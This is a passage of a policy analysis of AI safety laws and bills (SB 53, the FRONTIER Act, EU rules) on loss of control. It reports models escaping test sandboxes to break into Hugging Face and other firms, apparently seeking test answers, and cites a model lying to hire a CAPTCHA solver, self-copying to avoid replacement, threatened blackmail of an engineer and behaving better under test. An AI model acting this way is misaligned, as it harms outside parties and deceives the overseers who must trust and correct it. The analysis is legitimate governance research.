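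Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if he is right, the state might struggle to win a case, because SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a change to their frameworks and OpenAI could argue that a clarification on release day came before that deadline.

The second complaint, made in September, is harder to answer. OpenAI's new framework commits it to assessing each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

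OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. That may answer the complaint about hacking, but according to the Midas Project the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It may then have kept its promise to assign them, but there would still be the question of whether it met a separate duty to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments in the report on each new model.

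If each release counts as one violation, the most the state could recover for three is $3 million.

### As concrete as the plan

The September complaint is stronger because the promise was more precise. Anyone can check whether a safety report contains a tier for loss of control, while the February complaint depended on what a sentence meant. SB 53 requires developers to keep both promises equally, so a duty to follow one's own plan is only as concrete as the plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement to Forlini by saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

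In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how much a plan commits its author to. They borrowed their method from the study of how objects shape behavior, in which a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate refuses entry. They classified each feature of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. They also matched the risks the framework covers against the MIT taxonomy of 24 risks.

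They found that the framework requests evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and demands them in none. For AI that pursues its own goals, it requests some research but no systematic evaluation. They also concluded that it encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework also allows the chief executive to reject the safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, though a board committee oversees those decisions.

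The first result, "demands none", is partly built into the method. Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as just a PDF file, and a voluntary document can't force its author to do anything, so the same result would hold for almost any company policy at the time. The second result is also debatable. OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its procedures, which seems closer to allowing a release than encouraging one.

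The finding about the chief executive has held up better. SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding, which addresses the complaint that they had no legal force. But if a plan lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, doing so complies with the plan, so a prosecutor has no violation to pursue.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further than the policy that Coggins and colleagues studied. It has sections on risk tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, reporting incidents to outsiders, and approving changes to the framework. Loss of control is now a category with its own tiers. OpenAI presents the document as an account of how its practices fit particular legal requirements, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond those requirements. The company therefore has two plans, and its releases since May suggest that staff work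 from the older one, the Preparedness Framework.

### What publication has achieved

Public plans still help outsiders check on developers. The Midas Project could bring its complaints only because OpenAI had published its plans, and the METR and Future of Life Institute comparisons also depend on published text. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Outsiders could not have noticed this if the earlier promises had been private.

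Prosecutors can also test the statements that developers publish. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and general consumer law covers other safety claims. A company might respond by claiming less, but SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to describe their approach to all ten topics in the statute.

### Break-ins during tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the models had caused any trouble for customers. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that they seem to have been looking for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July,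 days before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

Other organizations then disclosed incidents of their own:

- Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.
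- Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in August.
- Google confirmed a similar breakout by Gemini, which *The Indian Express* reported in September had reached three companies.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

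In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to order changes. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further cases from press reports, including one involving an OpenAI agent and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and another involving an Anthropic model and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

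No company appears to have announced that it reported any of these incidents under SB 53. The companies probably didn't have to, since none of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and in its four cases Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, which might have counted as deception.

It is less clear whether the law covers the Hugging Face attack. The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests of deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, so KQED overstates the exception when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state would still have to prove the kind of deception the statute describes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not cite a legal duty.

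In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face incident, but these reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that he still considered the law strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the bill in 2025, asked in August for a stronger version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*), OpenAI wanted the state to make developers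 monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to require better security throughout development. A monitoring duty would address the biggest practical problem with the Hugging Face case, which is that OpenAI didn't know what its models were doing.

### What California's attorney general has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the first Midas Project complaint. He responded much faster to the Hugging Face attack, opening a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of that month. Around the same time, Duball's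 *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the state can base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of another law. The older laws have a practical advantage, because SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to change how it tests its models.

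The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by promising strict control over such tests. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

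No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The other labs' disclosures support him on that, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its public descriptions of them were true.

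The figure of 80 matters whatever the verdict. The attorney general learned it during an investigation, after Hugging Face had noticed the intruders and made the attack public. Otherwise the state might have heard nothing, because SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report any of the 80.

### The AI Office's first requests

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, access models and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the previous year, it had relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discuss how to assess and reduce risks. The Commission still prefers to check compliance through these talks.

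The Office has since used its formal powers for the first time. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the Office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Many of these providers probably have no duties on loss of control, because their models fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that a request is not a finding of breach. The Office doesn't appear to have fined a model developer or restricted a model yet.

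Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's early choices will influence whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. The requests for information are a sensible start, because a company must answer specific questions by a set date and the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if nobody has yet agreed on what level of risk is acceptable.

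## What do US executive orders and federal bills ask of frontier developers?

For a while, before any state had legislated, the US government could also demand information from frontier developers. In October 2023 President Biden signed a broad order on AI. It required companies that were training or planning to train the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

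Executive orders normally bind only officials. This one reached companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense and makes willful refusal a crime. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. State legislators later adopted the 10^26 threshold.

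The order gave three examples of abilities that made a model dangerous: helping people build weapons, helping them hack, and evading human control or oversight by deception. So loss of control appeared in a binding federal text about two years before California passed SB 53.

The duty was procedural, and the order gave nobody the power to object to a release, so a developer could report that its model had deceived its testers and release the model the next day. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report.

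### A voluntary process for cyber risk

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 covers only models' cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test how well it hacks. The order expressly states that it creates no licensing power. Under the five-question test, a developer that ignores the process violates no duty.

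No other frontier risk got an executive process that year. The most likely reason is that early access helps with cyber risk even if the developer changes nothing. If officials learn that a model can break into a common email server, the server's maker can write a patch, and hospitals can install it before the model comes out. Nobody could make similar use of 30 days' warning that a model resists shutdown, because the useful responses would be to fix the model or delay it, and the order doesn't let officials require either.

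Hacking is also easy to test because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and the government already has experts who can check and networks of its own to defend. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) describes this administration as wanting light regulation, but it can present such a process as national security.

The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow the scope is. A government tester who asks a model to hack learns what it can do, but not whether it will stay within the limits it was given. The break-in also happened during the company's own testing, which a pre-release window could easily miss.

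### Compulsory testing without a passing score

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

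This is a concrete duty, and much stronger than the voluntary process of 2026. But the ban on release applies to developers that don't cooperate, so a developer that handed over everything could still release a model that failed every test. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so legislators would have to decide later what should happen after a bad result.

The bill defines loss of control more broadly than any of the other federal texts. Its definition covers subverting oversight or shutdown, breaking rules set by designers or operators, and operating beyond the intended scope. This breadth does little harm in a bill that only calls for officials to study such events, but the definition would be unworkable as a trigger for reports because chatbots constantly break small rules.

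The bill had not become law a year later. In mid-September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (House of Representatives, 2026). The draft opens with a title on frontier AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it then covers workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

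*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the draft's whistleblower protections its best-thought-out provision because they covered the whole industry, never expired, and gave workers rights they could not sign away. Even so, groups representing industry, labor and civil society all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

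In July, the same two members introduced H.R. 9925, a shorter bill that covers only frontier models. This bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For the very large tier, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

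Because the federal bill counts spending, its definition of a large developer includes some companies that California's SB 53, which counts only revenue, leaves out. A startup that spent $3 billion in three years and had $200 million in revenue would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

### An incident report without an injury

Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, listing "Loss of control of such model" as its third kind of critical safety incident. It also drops the injury condition for stolen or altered weights, so developers would probably have to report a model that copied its own weights to a rented server, however "loss of control" is interpreted.

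The developer would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. A late report could cost up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a separate violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. These penalties would apply to every frontier developer, while California's apply only to large ones.

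The difference could be large in practice. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control, and OpenAI would have had three days to report each one that involved a model above the threshold.

However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. In the example of the break-in at the logistics firm, one lawyer would see loss of control because the agent left its test network, and another would disagree because the engineer stopped it at the first attempt. The Under Secretary may write rules on the format and procedure of reports, but the bill doesn't clearly grant the power to define the term. As a result, cautious developers would report far more than others. Adding a definition like the one in the EU's Code of Practice would solve most of this problem.

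### Who checks the plan

Much as in Illinois, large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they did. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require a federal official to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks must conform to these regulations, but the section that creates the duty lists nine topics and doesn't mention the regulations. Drafters could fix this omission in one line.

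Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to report at least every six months on whether the company's plan and safeguards are good enough, which no auditor has to judge under the state laws. The standard would be whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

That is a cost-benefit test, and it can give odd results. If a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 3% chance that it causes a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $15 billion and the model passes. The verifier could object only if the chance were above 4%. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points, and developers tend to be optimistic about benefits. This model would probably fail under the severity-first method that Gasiola and colleagues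 propose for the EU.

An unfavorable report would also have limited consequences. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days and tell the verifier within 14 days what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The bill sets fines for missing these deadlines, but none for rejecting the recommendations. It does require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is unclear whether the developer or the verifier would have to take the corrective action.

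The bill protects verifiers from liability for any catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing their license is meant to keep them honest. It might work, but the company under review still chooses and hires its verifier, and there may be few verifiers at first.

### The power to stop a model

The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

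An order could apply to a model that a company is still developing or uses only internally, while the EU's comparable powers apply to models on the market.

The procedure gives the Secretary little time. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, it would lapse on 15 April at the latest. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have until 10 April to decide. The Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order. That would leave five days to issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. Courts could overturn an arbitrary final order, but they normally couldn't review a provisional one first.

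An incident like the logistics break-in would not be enough on its own for the Secretary to use this power. The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as SB 53 does, so the Secretary would have to show that the risk of a disaster on that scale was present or impending. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised bans, but it would also prevent officials from using other routes when a case fell just short of the standard.

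The bill is weaker than the laws it would replace in at least two ways. First, it bans false statements by developers only in particular documents, such as transparency reports, registration statements and the largest companies' reports on what their verifiers found, while SB 53 covers materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them. Second, it doesn't protect whistleblowers. Any member of the public, including an employee, could send the Under Secretary a confidential report, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates the problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue at all. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who sent one.

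Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Trahan proposed revisions in November, but they don't change the bill unless a committee or the House adopts them.

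### A Senate draft, some outlines and a ban

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters on 11 September that Senate negotiators were debating a broader duty, which would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, companies would owe a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could block the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

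A duty of care is a standard like the one in Colorado's repealed act, so courts would probably apply it only after an accident. The blocking power matters more because officials could use it before one. It might also cover more cases than the House bill's emergency orders, if "unsafe" turned out to be a lower threshold than "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill under negotiation in the Senate may not cover loss of control. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on biological and nuclear threats. Negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and no committee would act before the November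 election.

Other proposals are at an even earlier stage, including the SAFE AI Act, which is an outline. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two more Democratic plans released on the same day in October. One is a framework on catastrophic risks from the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, and the other is a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers. An outline can promise a strict duty, but we can't judge that duty without its exact wording, since most of the gaps in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are in definitions and cross-references.

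A bill from September 2026 would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It is one of dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A ban is the strictest duty on paper, and this one would apply to a capability, which legislators rarely regulate. It would be enforceable only if an inspector could tell that a model was about to become superintelligent, preferably before training ended. A threshold based on computing operations would be clear but in the wrong place, because a more efficient method could reach the same ability with less computing. A test of abilities would measure the banned capability more directly, but the developer might learn the result only after building the system.

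The table leaves out the outlines, the superintelligence ban, and the June draft, whose frontier provisions the FRONTIER Act replaced. The row on the Senate draft relies on press reports because negotiators had not published any text.

| Text | Loss of control | Is harm needed to trigger a report? | Who checks | Can officials order a correction or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | Evading human control by deception, as an example of a dangerous capability | No; training a large model was enough | The developer, which sent in its test results | No |
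| June 2026 order | Not covered | No reports required | Government testers, if the developer agrees | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Long list, including breaking operators' rules | No incident reports; materials on request | Department of Energy | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable but undefined | No | Outside auditor yearly; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
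| Senate draft | No text published | No text published | Disputed | Yes, subject to challenge in court |

### Floor or ceiling

Nearly all of the federal proposals include preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. President Trump had tried to achieve some of this without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. He also asked for a proposal for a single federal framework. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

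The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

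Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. Those states could argue from the word "new" that the clause doesn't cover laws already in force when Congress acts, and a court would have to decide.

Two gaps look accidental. First, the ban on state rules protects every AI developer, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the states could no longer require incident reports and the federal government wouldn't. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap could only grow. The second gap is in timing. Preemption would start on enactment, since the bill sets no later date, but the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up the reporting system and developers have a year to publish their frameworks. For some months, a developer might not have to report an incident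 under either set of rules.

Supporters and critics disagree over whether a federal rule should be a floor, which states may build on, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. One critic told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for a floor. They also wanted the government to set the safety standards, because developers largely set their own under the existing laws.

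Supporters of a ceiling argue, fairly, that a frontier model is one product sold everywhere, so the strictest state's rules end up applying in every state. The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker here, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The narrower clause won over at least one opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases.

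The House bill would improve on the state laws in its provisions for incident reports, verification and the power to stop a model. But if it became a ceiling on state law as written, a safety employee in California would keep the full protection of the state's whistleblower statute only if a court decided that the statute fell outside the three preempted subjects.

### A new Congress in January

By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz said in September that any committee vote on a Senate bill would have to come in the short session after the election, which leaves a few weeks.

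Democrats did well in the November midterms. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. He sees this as a chance for lighter rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

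A bill like the FRONTIER Act seems the most likely to pass, since it has sponsors from both parties and includes the preemption that the White House wants. Until such a bill passes, state laws set the American rules on reporting. The New York and Illinois laws, which took their injury requirement from California, start to apply on 1 January.

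## Why do some risks become duties while others do not?

The injury requirement that New York and Illinois copied from California was a late change to SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One was to make developers report certain kinds of incident only if the incident causes harm. The committee had earlier approved a stricter version by 10 votes to 0.

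Lobbying therefore explains at least one gap in the duties on loss of control. It can't explain the whole pattern, because companies also lobby against rules on privacy and chatbots and sometimes lose. Lawmakers may also prefer to act on risks they can measure, that existing laws and agencies cover, or that have visible victims. Constitutional limits and party conflict may block some duties, and drafters may leave others vague on purpose.

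### Can anyone measure the risk?

The impact ratio measures bias, and tests of hacking ability also give clear results. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI later estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.

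Loss of control has no comparable scale. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law clause by clause and finds that its main requirements depend on tests nobody has developed. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something the field can't define binds nobody until someone can measure it. OpenAI wants a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work out the methods with developers, which would give companies a say in what counts as dangerous. According to Khan, experts haven't agreed on how to test for hacking or weapons skills either, so loss of control differs from those risks only in degree.

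Researchers do test for behavior that could lead to loss of control, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes several examples. GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, claiming to have impaired vision. Another model, due for replacement, copied its own code to the computer meant for its successor. When researchers told a Claude model that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, it indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

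Such tests show what a model may do in a staged scenario, and the results depend on how the scenario is set up. Suppose a model copies itself to another server in 6 of 200 trials (3%), but in 40 of 200 (20%) after researchers add a sentence saying it will soon be replaced. Both figures are correct, but neither is the probability that the model will escape from its developer next year. An impact ratio of 0.70, by contrast, describes what happened to real applicants. Inferring a failure rate below 1% from 300 tests without a failure is also unsound if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

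| Risk | What testers can count | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Selection rates for each group | How low a ratio is too low |
| Privacy | Records collected, hours until removal | Whether a trained model contains personal data |
| Unreliability | Errors on cases with known answers | Whether the cases resemble real use |
| Loss of human autonomy | Hours of use, errors that overseers miss | When persuasion becomes manipulation |
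| Loss of control | Misbehavior in staged scenes, actual escapes | What staged results imply about real use |

Job loss fits this explanation poorly. Employers know how many people they dismiss, and federal law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Yet GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* found only six bills in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effect on jobs. Their main aims are better data and support for training, through pilots, grants and employer tax credits.

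A duty covering AI layoffs would depend on their cause as well as their number. If an insurer dismisses 400 claims clerks in the year it buys an AI system and loses its biggest customer, nobody can say how many of the 400 lost their jobs to AI. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Even a perfect count would not be enough to create a duty, because the law generally doesn't treat cutting jobs as a wrong. A number helps lawmakers write a duty only after they have agreed that the conduct it measures is wrong.

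The lack of tests explains why no law limits the risk of loss of control, but not the gaps in reporting, since companies can count escapes that have already happened. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. The company evidently had a definition it could apply to its own records, whether or not it was the right one.

### A law to copy and an agency to enforce it

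Bias and privacy duties mostly extend older laws, and the 48-hour rule on intimate images is enforced by the FTC, which has policed companies for a century. Khan finds that frontier-safety proposals are also easier to legislate when they can build on existing laws or practices. Whistleblower protection is among the easiest parts because Congress can adapt the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, which protect employees who report financial wrongdoing. Transparency is the most "build-ready" part because developers already publish safety frameworks that a statute could use as models.

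For loss of control, legislators had a template that the companies had written themselves. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. The California Legislature made a similar finding in the statute, which describes published frameworks as an existing industry best practice. An expert panel appointed by Governor Newsom also drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The tobacco history supports a duty to disclose, but it is not a model for a duty to keep a machine under control.

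Colorado had a template and an enforcer for algorithmic bias, but its legislators repealed the duty of reasonable care before it took effect. Although California had no AI regulator in 2025, it created duties on loss of control by having reports sent to its emergency office. An established agency doesn't guarantee clear rules either. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents, but Khan writes that four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported.

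Templates influence what duties contain more than whether they exist. New York and Illinois could write their frontier laws quickly by copying California's definitions, including their gaps.

### Visible victims and recent incidents

The Assembly committee divides AI's risks by whether they have already hurt people. It puts deepfakes, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations in one group, and loss of human control in a "less-established" group of risks that experts still dispute. Newsom (2024) drew a similar line in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, where he refused to sign a bill on catastrophic harm but wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

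California's 2026 chatbot law is named after a teenager who died, and legislators could picture exactly whom it was meant to protect. Judging by the timing, an event may also have prompted the federal order on cyber risk. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The order only set up voluntary tests, so the event seems to have drawn attention to the risk without leading to a duty for developers.

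SB 53 doesn't fit this explanation. Newsom signed it about ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and no known victim of an escaped model had prompted it. The committee acknowledged that the evidence on rogue AI was small, though growing, but quoted the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared". Job loss doesn't fit either, because it has many identifiable victims who vote but has led to hardly any duties.

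### What California dropped after the 2024 veto

Drafting histories are the best evidence of bargaining because they show the same legislators addressing the same risk in successive texts. SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, passed in August 2024 and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, plus expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

Legislators strengthened some parts of the bill as they revised it. An early draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, would have created a state office to review developers' yearly certifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis proposed outside audits starting in 2028. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), moved the audits up to 2026 and replaced the office with a nine-member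 board.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down promptly, before it starts training | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer describes how it decides |
| Safety plan | Specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it | Developer describes its approach to ten topics |
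| Tests | Records detailed enough for others to repeat them | Published summaries |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some escapes that injure nobody | Within 15 days, mostly only after harm |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
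| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No duty |

The shutdown duty in California's vetoed AI safety bill would have been a concrete duty about control itself. A state official could have asked for a drill and timed it, without measuring how likely the model was to escape. But the duty set no time limit for "promptly", and it had a more serious gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that it applied to models a developer directly controls, so it might not have covered a copy that had already moved itself to someone else's server.

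Two less famous clauses of SB 1047 would probably have mattered more in 2026. One would have required plans to state their requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" compliance. OpenAI defended one of its releases that year partly by calling its own policy ambiguous, but under the bill that ambiguity could itself have been a violation.

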